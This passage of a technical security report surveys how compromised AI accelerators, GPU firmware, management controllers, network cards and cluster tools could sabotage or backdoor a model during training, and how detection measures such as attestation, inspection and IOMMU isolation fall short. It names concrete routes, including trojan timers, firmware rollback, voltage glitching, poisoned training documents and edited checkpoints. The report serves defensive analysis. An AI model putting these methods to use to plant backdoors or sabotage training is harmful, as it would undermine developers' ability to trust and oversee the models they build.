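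| Ahmed and colleagues | PYNQ-Z1 FPGA board | Two small networks; digits and CIFAR-10 | Up to 7.5% more of one type of circuit element | Accuracy down by 0.9 to 83 percentage points |

### Why training is a harder target

These backdoors work only on the tampered chip. If the customer moves the model to another accelerator, the backdoor is gone.

Putting the same kind of trojan in a training GPU wouldn't simply copy the backdoor into the model. Suppose the trojan replaces a weight of 0.05 with 0.8 each time the GPU fetches it for a multiplication. The gradients are then computed as if that weight were 0.8. If 0.8 makes the model worse, training lowers the stored weight, moving it away from the value the attacker wants, and adjusts other weights to compensate. To leave a lasting backdoor, the trojan would have to alter the gradients or the master weights themselves, and like any attack from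 inside a chip, it would be limited by its lack of information.

The circuit would also have to keep working as training changes the model. Warnecke and colleagues fine-tuned three classifiers for 20 passes through a small set of images and found that the backdoor still worked well. Their trojan finds weights by memory address, so it doesn't depend on their current values. But a large training run changes the weights far more, and a restart may put different weights at the same addresses.

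In the closest experiment on training, Cai and colleagues planted backdoors by corrupting activations during fine-tuning. They modelled memory faults, not a trojan, but a trojan could cause such faults much more easily than Rowhammer, because it could change the numbers as they pass through the chip. However, they assumed that the attacker could target the activations of one particular class of image. A trojan would have to recognise that class from the numbers alone, and nobody has shown a circuit that can.

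Sabotage needs much less information. A counter like the one in *FINN-Tro* works without any knowledge of the model. At one billion counts per second, a 50-bit counter takes 13 days to reach its limit, as long as the chip keeps power. Reflection's stress test lasts at least two hours, so it could miss a trojan that waits this long. The trojan might then start adding errors in the second half of a three-week run like Beam's. If only a few GPUs had the trojan, the developer could replace them and go back to a checkpoint, but if every GPU had it, the replacements would fail too.

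Someone who can put a trojan in every GPU may have little reason to attack training. Many companies run finished models on the same kinds of GPU they use to train them, so the attacker could interfere with the finished model directly.

### Looking for the circuit

The most direct check is to take a chip apart layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the intended layout. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One team made small changes to the layouts to stand in for trojans, and a second team tried to find them. According to Electronics For You, the second team found every change on the chips made with 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre processes. They had trouble at 28 nanometres, where a speck of dirt could hide a whole row of logic cells. They also raised about 500 false alarms among 1.5 million cells.

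At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. Nvidia's H100 has about 80 billion transistors and is made with a much finer process than any of the four chips. In innovations report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker, a member of the team, suggests that specialised microscopes, clean rooms and machine learning would improve the results. Even with perfect pictures, inspecting one chip would provide only indirect evidence about the thousands of others in the cluster, because the inspection destroys the chip. The inspector also needs a trusted layout to compare the pictures with. If a purchased block or a design tool added the trojan, the layout already contains it and the pictures will match.

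Warnecke and colleagues are much more pessimistic about inspection than Puschner and colleagues, although Christof Paar worked on both studies. The studies differ mostly in their assumptions. Puschner and colleagues had the correct layout, while Warnecke and colleagues consider a customer who has to reconstruct an unknown circuit and then decide which parts of it are malicious.

Designers can also try to leave no room in a chip's layout for a trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three experts tried to insert trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

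### Measuring power and timing

Extra logic uses some power and can slow nearby signals, so testers can compare a suspect chip with one they know to be clean. Clements and Lao warn that this works poorly for small trojans, because chips from the same production line already differ slightly. The whole *FINN-Tro* design used about 2 watts, within 9 milliwatts of the clean version. On a GPU that draws 1,000 watts, a 9-milliwatt difference would be less than one part in 100,000. The comparison is also useless if every available chip has the same trojan.

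Amgain and colleagues argue that their circuit is practically impossible to detect this way, but they didn't run any hardware tests. The increase in power use ranged from about 0.02 percent in some accelerators to 3.4 percent in a very compact one, where their claim is weaker.

### Testing the chip's answers

Factory tests feed a chip many inputs and check its outputs. They catch a trojan only if one of those inputs triggers it. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, trying every value at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A trojan triggered by several events in a row is even harder to find, because testers can't try every sequence of inputs either.

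Customers can instead compare the accelerator's answers with those of the same model running on other hardware. Warnecke and colleagues think this could reveal that something is wrong, but only if some test inputs contain the trigger, and it wouldn't identify the trigger. They also suggest changing the order in which the accelerator receives the weights, so that the trojan can no longer locate the ones it is meant to replace. This would block their own attack without detecting it, but wouldn't stop a trojan that simply counts.

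### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The best-known public accusation about hidden functions in AI chips concerns tracking and remote shutdown, not altered calculations. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a GPU the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) reports that the regulator considered the chip's tracking and remote-shutdown technology a backdoor. Here, "backdoor" means hidden access to the chip, not hidden behaviour in a model.

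The regulator gave two grounds for the summons, according to TRT World. American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and American AI experts, whom the regulator didn't name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature tracking and shutdown technology. The announcement presented no circuit analysis or demonstration. Some Chinese experts who defended the summons were cautious, and CTILS's *Experts* (2025) describes the harm Nvidia's business would suffer if the risks were "validated".

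CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that Nvidia denied its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A Chinese regulator had summoned the company about two weeks after the US government allowed H20 sales to China to resume. The regulator's announcement didn't show that the chips contain a backdoor, but Nvidia's denial can't rule one out because chips are so hard to inspect.

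Americans have proposed location checks for chips. In one common design, the chip answers a signed message from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within 10 milliseconds over optical fibre means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Such a check shows roughly where a chip is but doesn't change its calculations. A remote shutdown could stop a training run but couldn't plant a backdoor in the model.

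The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called the requirements untested and possibly infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) reports that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this. It also reports that in November 2026 the bill was one of three chip-security measures that might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill.

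IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will now make some cloud companies outside the US run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software confirms which Nvidia products a company has and where they are, for use in US government audits. This makes the Chinese regulator's concern about tracking more plausible for Nvidia's products in general, but it is not evidence of a hidden circuit in the H20.

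## How is accelerator firmware protected, and what do signatures and attestation leave open?

Nvidia's training GPUs start only firmware that carries the company's signature, and they can prove to another computer which firmware they started. This makes it hard for an outsider to install malicious firmware. But in 2026, researchers took control of the security processor in A100-class cards through a flaw in code that Nvidia had signed. The checks also wouldn't stop malicious firmware that Nvidia signed itself. The published attacks unlocked disabled features or extracted secrets, and nobody has shown one that alters a training run.

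For an attacker, firmware has an advantage over a hidden circuit because they can change it after the GPU has gone into use.

### The processors inside a GPU

An Nvidia H100 GPU contains several small processors that run firmware, separate from the units that do the model's arithmetic. Nvidia publishes little about them, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) works out their roles by comparing recorded messages between Nvidia's drivers and the GPU with the company's patents. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware for the next stage. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU and manages its resources. A third processor, SEC2, decrypts incoming data, checks signed commands and wipes memory after programs finish using it.

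Malicious firmware on the GSP could in principle overwrite weights, optimizer state or compiled kernels, because the GSP can copy data into GPU memory, including the region that Nvidia shields from the host server. The firmware might also lower the voltage until the arithmetic became unreliable and leave the resulting errors out of the logs. The host may be at risk too. On an older Nvidia GPU, researchers ran malicious code on an auxiliary processor that could read and write any part of the host's memory, and they found ways around the IOMMU, the circuit that should prevent this.

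To plant a backdoor, the firmware would also have to find the right weights. Gu and colleagues found that programs launch kernels and move data mainly through Nvidia's user-level software, where the system driver does not monitor these operations. The GSP communicates only with the system driver, so it probably never receives a message identifying which memory holds a particular layer's weights. Malicious firmware would have to recognise the weights from the memory contents, or the attacker would have to learn the layout some other way and send it in an update.

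### From a fixed key to a running GPU

A digital signature lets a GPU check that its firmware came from the manufacturer. Nvidia calculates a hash of the firmware file and signs it with a private key. The GPU recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key, so any change to the file makes the check fail. Nvidia began enforcing this check on consumer cards with the GeForce 900 series, after fraudsters had sold cards with the wrong firmware, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools*. Hobbyists eventually found a way round it.

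The checks need a starting point that no attacker can rewrite. On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the generations that include the H100 and GB300, this is a program fixed permanently in the FSP at the factory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver sends the FSP the address of a first-stage program, along with its hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP checks these and starts the program, which then checks and starts the GSP's main firmware. The FSP must also confirm that the public key is Nvidia's, since an attacker could otherwise supply their own key and a matching signature. Chip designers usually do this by storing a hash of the genuine key in the chip.

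Some servers have another security chip on the circuit board. According to an Nvidia forum answer, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, this chip comes before the FSP in the chain. Gu and colleagues explain that both check the FSP's firmware.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), adds that hardware prevents anyone from modifying loaded firmware until the next reset. It concludes that the GPU will always run only authentic, uncorrupted firmware. That may be true of the stored code, but an attacker who finds a flaw in genuine code can sometimes control what it does without modifying it.

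An attacker may not always need to modify the firmware. The FSP also gives access to settings, including ECC and confidential computing, that software can change without a firmware update. Someone with the necessary privileges could switch off ECC, one of the main defences against Rowhammer.

A signature also stays valid after someone finds a flaw in the code. If version 5 of Nvidia's firmware fixes a flaw, an attacker could roll the chip back to version 4, which is still validly signed, and exploit the flaw there. A common defence is to record a minimum version in *fuses*, tiny links that a chip can blow but never restore. Once the minimum is 5, the chip rejects version 4. Nertney and Mandakolathur list rollback among the threats that Nvidia's confidential-computing mode covers. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* describes going back from Hopper server firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier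 as "not supported", which leaves it unclear whether the hardware would block it.

AMD's first Epyc server processors did not prevent old firmware from being reinstalled. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) analyses flaws in the firmware of their security processor. AMD had fixed the flaws, but a dishonest cloud provider could reinstall the vulnerable version, extract the processor's keys and forge its attestation.

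### AMD, Google and Caliptra

AMD's GPUs have a similar security processor, which checks and loads the firmware for other parts of the chip. Google uses its own security chip, Titan, to check the firmware that starts its servers, but it has published little about the firmware inside its AI accelerators (TPUs). Outsiders therefore have less information about TPUs than about Nvidia's GPUs, which are themselves mostly closed.

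*Caliptra* is an open design for the first link in the chain. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed it as a block that designers can build into processors and accelerators, and published its circuit description, permanent start-up code and firmware. The block checks and measures firmware and holds the keys for attestation. It also lets the chip's owner, such as a cloud company, sign its firmware alongside the manufacturer. But the firmware that Caliptra measures can remain secret, and Caliptra is small compared with it. A published design also doesn't prove that the factory built the circuit as described.

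### One attestation exchange

Secure boot protects the GPU from unsigned firmware, while attestation lets someone else find out what the GPU started. Suppose a developer wants to check an H100 before giving it work. A program called a verifier, running in the virtual machine that will use the GPU, goes through these steps:

1. It sends the GPU a random number that it hasn't used before.
2. It collects five certificates, which link the key that signs the GPU's reports to Nvidia's root certificate. It replaces the root with its own trusted copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a fake, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the others.
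3. It receives a signed report containing the random number, the firmware version and 64 records, each with a hash of a piece of firmware or configuration.
4. It downloads Nvidia's reference values for that version and checks their signature.
5. It compares the records with the reference values, and the GPU fails if any of them differ.

If an intruder installed different firmware and presented a report recorded earlier, the random number would be wrong. If they let the GPU make a new report, the hashes would be wrong. The signing key would change too, because the GPU derives it from measurements of the firmware and a secret in its fuses. But an old, flawed release could match its own reference values, and the verifier would reject it only if Nvidia had revoked those values or the developer had set a minimum version.

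Nvidia describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Attestation provides much better evidence that a system is authentic and unmodified than that it is operating as intended.

| Question | Does a valid report settle it? |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Nvidia GPU? | Yes, unless someone has extracted its keys |
| Is the report current? | Yes, because it contains the new random number |
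| Did the GPU start known, signed firmware? | Yes, for the components the report covers |
| Has someone taken control of that firmware since? | No, because the hashes could stay the same |
| Is the firmware free of flaws and hidden functions? | No |
| Does the circuit match Nvidia's design? | No |
| Will the GPU's results be right? | No |

Untampered GPUs can also fail attestation. Nvidia has warned that some Hopper GPUs fail with certain driver versions because of a memory repair. The repair blows fuses to disable faulty HBM channels, which changes the measurements. If 1 percent of the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU cluster had such repairs, about 100 would fail for a harmless reason. Staff who often see these failures may start to dismiss them, which would help an attacker go unnoticed.

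### Protecting a GPU from its own server

*Confidential computing* aims to protect a customer's programs and data from whoever controls the server. The customer's work runs in a virtual machine whose memory the Intel or AMD processor encrypts. The virtual machine and the GPU also encrypt the data they exchange and attach to each message a tag that reveals any change. An intruder who controls the host's operating system therefore can't rewrite weights on their way to the GPU without being detected. Nvidia's confidential computing mode also limits the BMC to basic information about the card's health.

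Gu and colleagues tested how well this works on an H100. They read about 4.2 million addresses through which the host can reach the GPU's internal controls. Turning the mode on cut the number that returned a non-zero value from about 333,000 to 1,042. Nvidia doesn't fully document what the remaining addresses do, so the team couldn't tell whether any were dangerous.

They found a clearer weakness in the messages between the driver and the GSP. The commands are encrypted, but the entries that track the queue are not, so an attacker on the host might repeat, reorder or drop commands. This could disrupt a job, though the team didn't show that it could steer one. They also couldn't assess the path that carries a training program's kernels and most of its data, because Nvidia's software for it is closed-source.

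The protection covers only part of a large pretraining run. According to the August 2025 white paper, one virtual machine can have at most eight GPUs, and the links between those GPUs are encrypted on Blackwell but not on Hopper. Such a run exchanges gradients among thousands of GPUs in different servers, and the developer would have to protect that traffic separately.

Physical access weakens the protection further. One of the white paper's goals is to prevent devices on the PCIe or memory connections from leaking data. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses such a device to record encrypted traffic between a processor and its DDR5 memory. The device costs under $1,000. The encryption always produced the same output for the same data at the same address, and the researchers used these patterns to extract keys that Intel processors use for attestation.

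TEE.fail doesn't read the GPU's own memory, because that memory (HBM) sits inside the GPU's package. But the GPU's protection depends on the virtual machine that controls it. A dishonest operator could use a forged processor report to persuade a customer that a job was running in a protected machine when it wasn't, then read or alter the job's data. The attacker has to open the server and control its operating system, so the threat comes mainly from data centre staff or someone who handles the machine before delivery.

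### How researchers took over A100-class cards

The best evidence on breaking Nvidia's firmware protection comes from people who wanted cheaper GPUs. In 2021, Nvidia released the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card that uses the same chip as the A100 but has much of its memory and computing power disabled. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* described a software tool that raised one version's usable memory from 8 to 64 gigabytes.

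Jon Pry of Arizona State University had published a way to break into the card's security processor two months earlier. According to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026), a boot program signed by Nvidia copied data into the processor's memory without limiting its length. Data that was too long overwrote the values that determined what the program did next, which gave Pry control of the processor's most privileged mode. The attack ran from software on the host, without opening the card or using the signing keys. Resetting the card and reinstalling the driver didn't undo the changes.

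*FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), presented at a September 2026 conference in Darmstadt, described an attack on what was probably the same flaw. Nvidia encrypts this boot code and ships each piece in two versions, one for production and one for testing, with separate keys. The encryption turned identical blocks into identical output, which revealed where the files contained only zeros. The test key was a rearrangement of a well-known constant. With that key, Krohn's group could read the code and work out how to exploit it.

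The group had broken the secrecy of Nvidia's test code and the security of a boot program, but not the signature chain, and Krohn describes no forged production signature. This may matter little to a GPU's owner, because an attacker can get control of the security processor either way. Exploiting genuine code also leaves its hash unchanged, so comparing hashes wouldn't reveal the attack.

Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, attacked the hardware beneath the firmware. Voltage faults are easier to aim at a chip during startup, because it goes through the same steps each time. Kate used one to gain the ability to blow arbitrary fuses. Kate argues that blowing a fuse should only ever add restrictions, but on this chip blowing some fuses removes them. An unlocked card did 16-bit arithmetic 18 percent faster than a retail A100. The method requires physical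 access to the card, so it would be more useful to someone who intercepts a delivery than to a remote intruder. Kate used it to unlock features, not to install malicious firmware.

It is unclear how much of this applies to newer GPUs. The flawed boot program belongs to the Ampere generation, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, Hopper and Blackwell don't use that stage. King of Computer Media argues that the flaw still undermines confidence in confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell, which also relies on secure firmware. The concern is reasonable, but Pry's attack doesn't demonstrate a flaw in those GPUs. Similar mistakes could recur, though. hexkyz and SciresM (2021) had already described exploiting an earlier processor from the same Falcon family, in the Nintendo Switch.

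### When the malicious firmware has a valid signature

An attacker with the right signing key wouldn't need to find a flaw. In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software. Both had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used the certificates to make malware look legitimate. The thieves didn't get the keys for GPU firmware, and most large training clusters run Linux rather than Windows.

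A stolen firmware signing key would be far more serious, because malicious firmware signed with it would pass secure boot. Attestation could still expose the firmware, since its hashes wouldn't match Nvidia's published reference values. To avoid this, the thief would also need to get false reference values signed or target only developers who don't use attestation.

Nvidia, or a government that could compel it, could sign malicious firmware, publish matching reference values and send out both as a normal update. The GSP's firmware usually comes with the driver, so developers would install it routinely. They could keep the same version for a whole training run, which would prevent the vendor from using updates to send new instructions once it knew more about the model. But they would miss security fixes, and the version they kept might already contain the malicious code.

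A public log of firmware releases would make it harder to target one customer. The vendor would have to add the hash of every version to a list that it can't later edit, and developers would reject any version that isn't on it. A special version for one customer would then be visible to everyone. Apple already uses this approach for the servers that process some AI requests from its devices. But if the vendor gave every customer the same malicious firmware, the log would look normal and would mainly serve as a record for later investigators.

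Someone therefore has to examine the firmware itself. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, has a programme in which approved security companies review firmware and sign a report tied to the hash of the version they examined. Reviewers can still miss a deliberate flaw, especially one that looks like an ordinary mistake. The unchecked copy in Nvidia's boot program could have been an accident, yet it was enough to give an attacker control of the security processor.

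Reviewers also need to know that the code they read is the code the GPU runs. With *reproducible builds*, anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file as the vendor, so the hashes match. This would expose a change slipped in after the review, but it requires the vendor to share its source code and build tools. Nvidia has published the source of some of its drivers, but most of the firmware inside its GPUs remains closed. Encryption makes outside review even harder. Krohn's group had to guess a key before it could read the boot code.

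To avoid relying on one vendor, developers can also recompute a sample of training steps on a second company's accelerators, which would run different firmware under different keys. This could expose a large change to the results even if Nvidia had signed the firmware that made it. Changes small enough to pass as rounding differences could still go undetected.

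## What could an intruder do from management controllers, network cards and DPUs?

Someone who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can often take over its operating system, and may keep that control after the operators reinstall the system. An intruder who controls a network card or DPU can also get access to the gradients and weights that travel between servers. Researchers and criminals have broken into many BMCs, but nobody has published a case of an intruder using one to change a model in training. An intruder with that much access would usually find it easier to edit the training code or a checkpoint than to alter gradients or weights in transit.

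### What a BMC can do to its server

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory, storage chip and operating system. In *Lights Out*, a 2026 talk for the security company runZero, Moore explains that the BMC starts before the rest of the server and runs until someone cuts the mains power. An administrator can use it to control the server's power, install firmware, see the server's screen, type on its keyboard and start the server from a disk image. Anyone who takes over the BMC can do the same.

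In *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, Nvidia's security team examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. They used the BMC to change the server's start-up options and gain control of its operating system without a password. They also used it to rewrite the server's start-up settings and turn off secure boot.

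Some management controllers (BMCs) can read and write the server's memory directly, and the operating system can't detect it. In 2019, researchers used HPE's iLO 4 controller to recover encryption keys from the memory of a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. The controller reached the memory through a 16-megabyte window. During training, servers hold checkpoint data in their memory while saving it. For Reflection's Beam, that would be about 5 gigabytes per server if the data is spread evenly, or roughly 300 times the size of the window. The IOMMU, which limits what devices can access, can block this direct memory access, and Moore found the method harder to use on newer controllers.

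GPU memory is less exposed to the BMC. On Nvidia's eight-GPU Hopper boards, a separate controller called the HMC manages the GPUs. In March 2025, Nvidia published a high-severity security bulletin about these boards, which included a flaw that could let a BMC administrator become an HMC administrator too. But the GPUs would still check the signature on any firmware the intruder tried to install.

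### Why reinstalling the server may not remove an intruder

Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's disk doesn't remove malicious code from the BMC, because the BMC's firmware is stored on a separate chip. Even a BMC firmware update can fail to remove it, because the firmware already running usually carries out the update and reports whether it worked.

The iLOBleed implant took advantage of this. The Iranian security company Amnpardaz found it in HPE servers in 2021, and according to Moore it had been active since about 2020. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed faked the update and stayed in place. It could also wipe the server's disks on command. The implant is good evidence that attackers can hide in a BMC for a long time, but it had no known connection with AI training.

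Signature checks meant to keep such implants out have also failed. In September 2025, the security company Binarly described two flaws that let malicious firmware pass the checks on Supermicro's BMCs. One also bypassed the *root of trust*, the protected component that checks the firmware each time the BMC starts. An attacker first needed administrator access to the BMC. That January, Supermicro had issued an incomplete fix for a related flaw.

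Malicious code can also be stored outside the firmware. Moore found that, on about four generations of one maker's controllers, an unsigned backup of the BMC's settings could add a program that ran at every start. Resetting the controller didn't remove the program, and a check of the firmware alone would miss it because the firmware was unchanged.

### How an intruder reaches the BMCs

In a well-designed cluster, each BMC has its own network port, connected to a management network that ordinary users can't reach. But on some servers, the BMC shares the main network card's port. Its traffic then goes through a switch port whose access rules the operators wrote for the server, and those rules may accidentally expose the BMC.

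Even with separate ports, an intruder may be able to cross from one network to the other through the server. On many models, a program with full privileges on the server can create a BMC account without knowing any BMC password. Someone who breaks into one training server could use its BMC to enter the management network and attack the other BMCs. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* warns that the flaws it found may let attackers get around network separation in this way.

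The research covered firmware from Dell, HPE, Supermicro, AMI and others, and OpenBMC, an open-source project that several makers build on. Moore's team confirmed 123 vulnerabilities in management devices from 31 makers. Attackers need a valid login to exploit most of them, but four chains of flaws give administrator access without one. The team used language models heavily, processing 38 billion tokens in a month, so other groups could probably find similar flaws quickly.

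The team also examined 130,448 management devices on company networks. Before this research, known flaws let an attacker easily break into 8.3 percent of them without a login. The new flaws raised that to 29.2 percent. These were ordinary company networks, so the figures may overstate the risk at a careful AI developer, but they suggest that being on an internal network is weak protection.

### Network cards that write to GPU memory

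Large training clusters often move data directly between the network and GPU memory, because copying it through the server's main memory would be slow. The training software sets aside a buffer in GPU memory, and the driver tells the network card where it is. The card issues a numerical key for that buffer, and the software sends the key and the buffer's address to the server that will send the data. When data arrives with the right key, the card writes it straight to the buffer. The receiving server's main processor never handles the data, so security software running there can't inspect it.

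Standard versions of this protocol send the keys unencrypted. In 2021, researchers at ETH Zurich found that several network cards issued predictable keys and showed that an attacker could inject packets that read or changed another machine's memory. They attacked ordinary server memory, but direct transfers to GPUs rely on the same kind of key.

A malicious network card could try to read or write any memory the server allows it to reach, without needing a key. The IOMMU should limit this, but Nvidia has long told operators of many systems, in its documentation for direct transfers, to turn off the IOMMU or set it to pass addresses through unchanged. This conflicts with the company's 2026 advice to use IOMMU isolation against Rowhammer, so operators need to check what their servers support.

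A DPU can do more than an ordinary network card. Cloud companies use DPUs to keep customers apart, because a customer who controls a server still can't switch off rules that run on the DPU. An intruder who takes over the DPU can monitor or change traffic from outside the server, and reinstalling the server won't remove them. DPUs also have management weaknesses, and Moore's research on how far an intruder could escalate their access included Nvidia's BlueField-3.

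An altered network card could badly damage a training run. If it changed a nearly complete gradient total, the error could reach every replica undiluted. Network checksums detect accidental changes in transit, but not changes the card makes before calculating the checksum. However, the card handles only part of the traffic. In Reflection's cluster, GPUs in the same rack exchange data over a separate link, so the network cards mainly carry traffic between racks.

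### Tools that manage the whole cluster

An intruder could gain control of every GPU in a large run by taking over the software that manages the servers, whereas a single server would give them only a tiny part of the run.

Nvidia Infrastructure Controller, a tool of this kind, automates the setup and maintenance of physical servers. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed 14 flaws in the tool on 22 September 2026. The worst, rated 9.8 out of 10, was a set of login credentials built into the software. Another was an important function that didn't require a login. Version 2.0 fixed all 14.

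Tools like this often store the BMC passwords and install operating systems and firmware. An intruder could use one to make the same change on every server, leaving the developer no clean machine to compare with. An intruder could therefore cause a common-mode fault without a dishonest chip vendor, though the developer can undo the fault more easily when it is in software they can replace.

Another Nvidia tool, Unified Fabric Manager, controls InfiniBand networks, which connect the servers in many AI clusters. In August 2026, Nvidia fixed several flaws in it. According to *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Son, 2026), the most serious flaw could let a logged-in user run their own code and gain higher privileges. Nobody had confirmed any attacks that used it.

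An intruder who controlled this management tool could delay a run by cutting connections or sending traffic along slower routes. To change gradients, the intruder would also need control of a card, switch or server on their route, because gradients travel between the servers without passing through the tool.

### The NHN Cloud intrusion

In early December 2026, NHN Cloud announced that an outsider had accessed servers at South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju, which it operates, and installed malware. Asia Business Daily's *NHN Cloud Recruits Users for National AI Data Center High-Performance Computing* describes the centre as serving companies, universities and research institutions. The intruder apparently did not get in through a BMC or DPU.

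The first attempt came at 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, according to NHN Cloud's notice, quoted by 이 (2026) in *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹*. The attacker used a flaw in Nvidia's GPU driver to get into a *container*, an isolated environment for running programs on a shared server. NHN Cloud later found signs that some customers' virtual machines had communicated with outside addresses. It had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

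钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* reports that the attacker also broke into a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one server. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) notes that the company hasn't explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. It also hasn't disclosed the driver version or the number of customers affected.

A hypervisor normally has full control of its virtual machines, so the attacker may have been able to alter training jobs inside them. The intrusion is evidence that attackers can reach AI servers through the GPU driver, but none of these reports mentions an altered model.

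### From access to a changed model

An intruder who controls a DPU and wants to plant a backdoor by changing gradients would first have to find the right ones. As with a tampered chip, the numbers passing through are unlabeled, and a 400-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 25 billion BF16 numbers each second.

They would also have to make the changes quickly, because a one-megabyte block passes through such a connection in about 20 microseconds. Holding data back for longer would slow the exchange and make the other GPUs wait.

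The attack then has to survive restarts, after which a server may hold different weights. An implant in the DPU could remain in place but change the wrong numbers. To correct this, the intruder would have to send it new instructions, and that traffic could expose the intruder. At NHN Cloud, connections to outside addresses were among the signs of the break-in.

| What the intruder controls | What they could do | What they would still need to plant a backdoor |
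|---|---|---|
| One server's BMC | Cut its power, change its start-up settings and often take over its operating system | The design of the model and the right changes |
| A network card or DPU | Delay or alter some of the data passing between servers | The meaning of the data and a way to change it fast enough |
| The network management tool | Disrupt or reroute traffic | Control of a device that handles the data, plus the right changes |
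| The server management tool | Install altered software on many servers | The right changes and a way to hide them |

Sabotage needs far less information. GPUs in most large runs wait for one another at every step, so slowing one server can slow thousands of GPUs. Moore found commands in six makers' BMC firmware that could lower the main processor's power limit or slow the server's memory. The firmware marked these commands as available to ordinary BMC users, though Moore cautions that this doesn't show what each device allows in practice. Operators might mistake the slowed server for a faulty one, but they would probably still replace it.

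An intruder who wanted to plant a backdoor would usually do better to move from the BMC or DPU to the server's operating system. There, the intruder could read the training code, which names the model's layers, and the job settings, which specify the data and the learning rate. The intruder could then add poisoned documents to the training text and let ordinary training change the weights, instead of calculating changes to billions of gradients. The poisoned documents would still affect training after a restart if the job kept reading the altered files.

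Checkpoints are also easier to edit than data in transit, because they usually include a label for each block of weights and don't change while the intruder works. A training job loads the altered weights the next time it restarts from that checkpoint. But the intruder would have to edit a recent checkpoint before a newer one replaced it, and find changes that would last through the remaining training.

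A developer can detect altered files by comparing the running code with a trusted copy, or a checkpoint with a hash calculated earlier. Changing numbers in transit leaves no altered file, so an intruder who expected a careful investigation might accept the extra difficulty. Most intruders, though, would find the BMC more useful for regaining access after the operators had cleaned the server.

### Protecting the management path

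Moore recommends switching off IPMI, an old protocol for managing BMCs, wherever possible. By design, IPMI makes a BMC send anyone who names a valid account a value they can use to test password guesses on their own computer. About 47 percent of the devices in the company sample gave out such values. Operators should also close the channel that lets a server create accounts on its own BMC. Giving each BMC a dedicated port and its own isolated network would make it harder for an intruder to move from one BMC to another.

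Checking the BMC's firmware at every start can catch an implant like iLOBleed. The check should run on a separate chip, since malicious BMC firmware could fake the result of its own check. As with GPU firmware, the check won't stop someone from exploiting a flaw in genuine code. Nvidia found that the AMI firmware lacked several standard protections against such attacks, and advises customers to demand them from suppliers. Reflection's stress test for returning servers might miss a BMC implant, because the GPUs could still calculate correctly.

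Encrypting the traffic between servers helps, but how much depends on which device encrypts it. If the network card does, a tampered switch can't change the data unnoticed, but a tampered card can, because it handles the data before encryption. Encrypting on the GPU would protect against a tampered card as well. However, some clusters save time by having switches add up gradients in transit, and those switches can't do ordinary addition on encrypted numbers.

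Some servers can use the IOMMU to restrict a network card to the buffers it needs for communication, even when the card transfers data directly to and from GPU memory. A malicious card could still corrupt gradients in those buffers, but it couldn't reach master weights stored elsewhere in GPU memory.

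## Would checks for silent data corruption expose deliberate faults?

Checks for accidental hardware errors would probably expose a deliberate fault that keeps recurring on a few GPUs, because the developer can compare those GPUs with healthy ones. The checks are much weaker against a fault that occurs only when triggered, and comparing identical GPUs can't reveal a fault that all of them share. Engineers rarely need to know why a GPU went wrong before they replace it, so they could stop an attack without recognising it.

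All the evidence here concerns accidental faults, but much of it comes from training on around 10,000 GPUs, which is far closer to frontier pretraining than any published attack.

### How often accidental corruption happens

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes six of the run's 419 unexpected interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days on about 16,000 GPUs. Tyagi and colleagues note that Google estimated one event every week or two for the first Gemini models.

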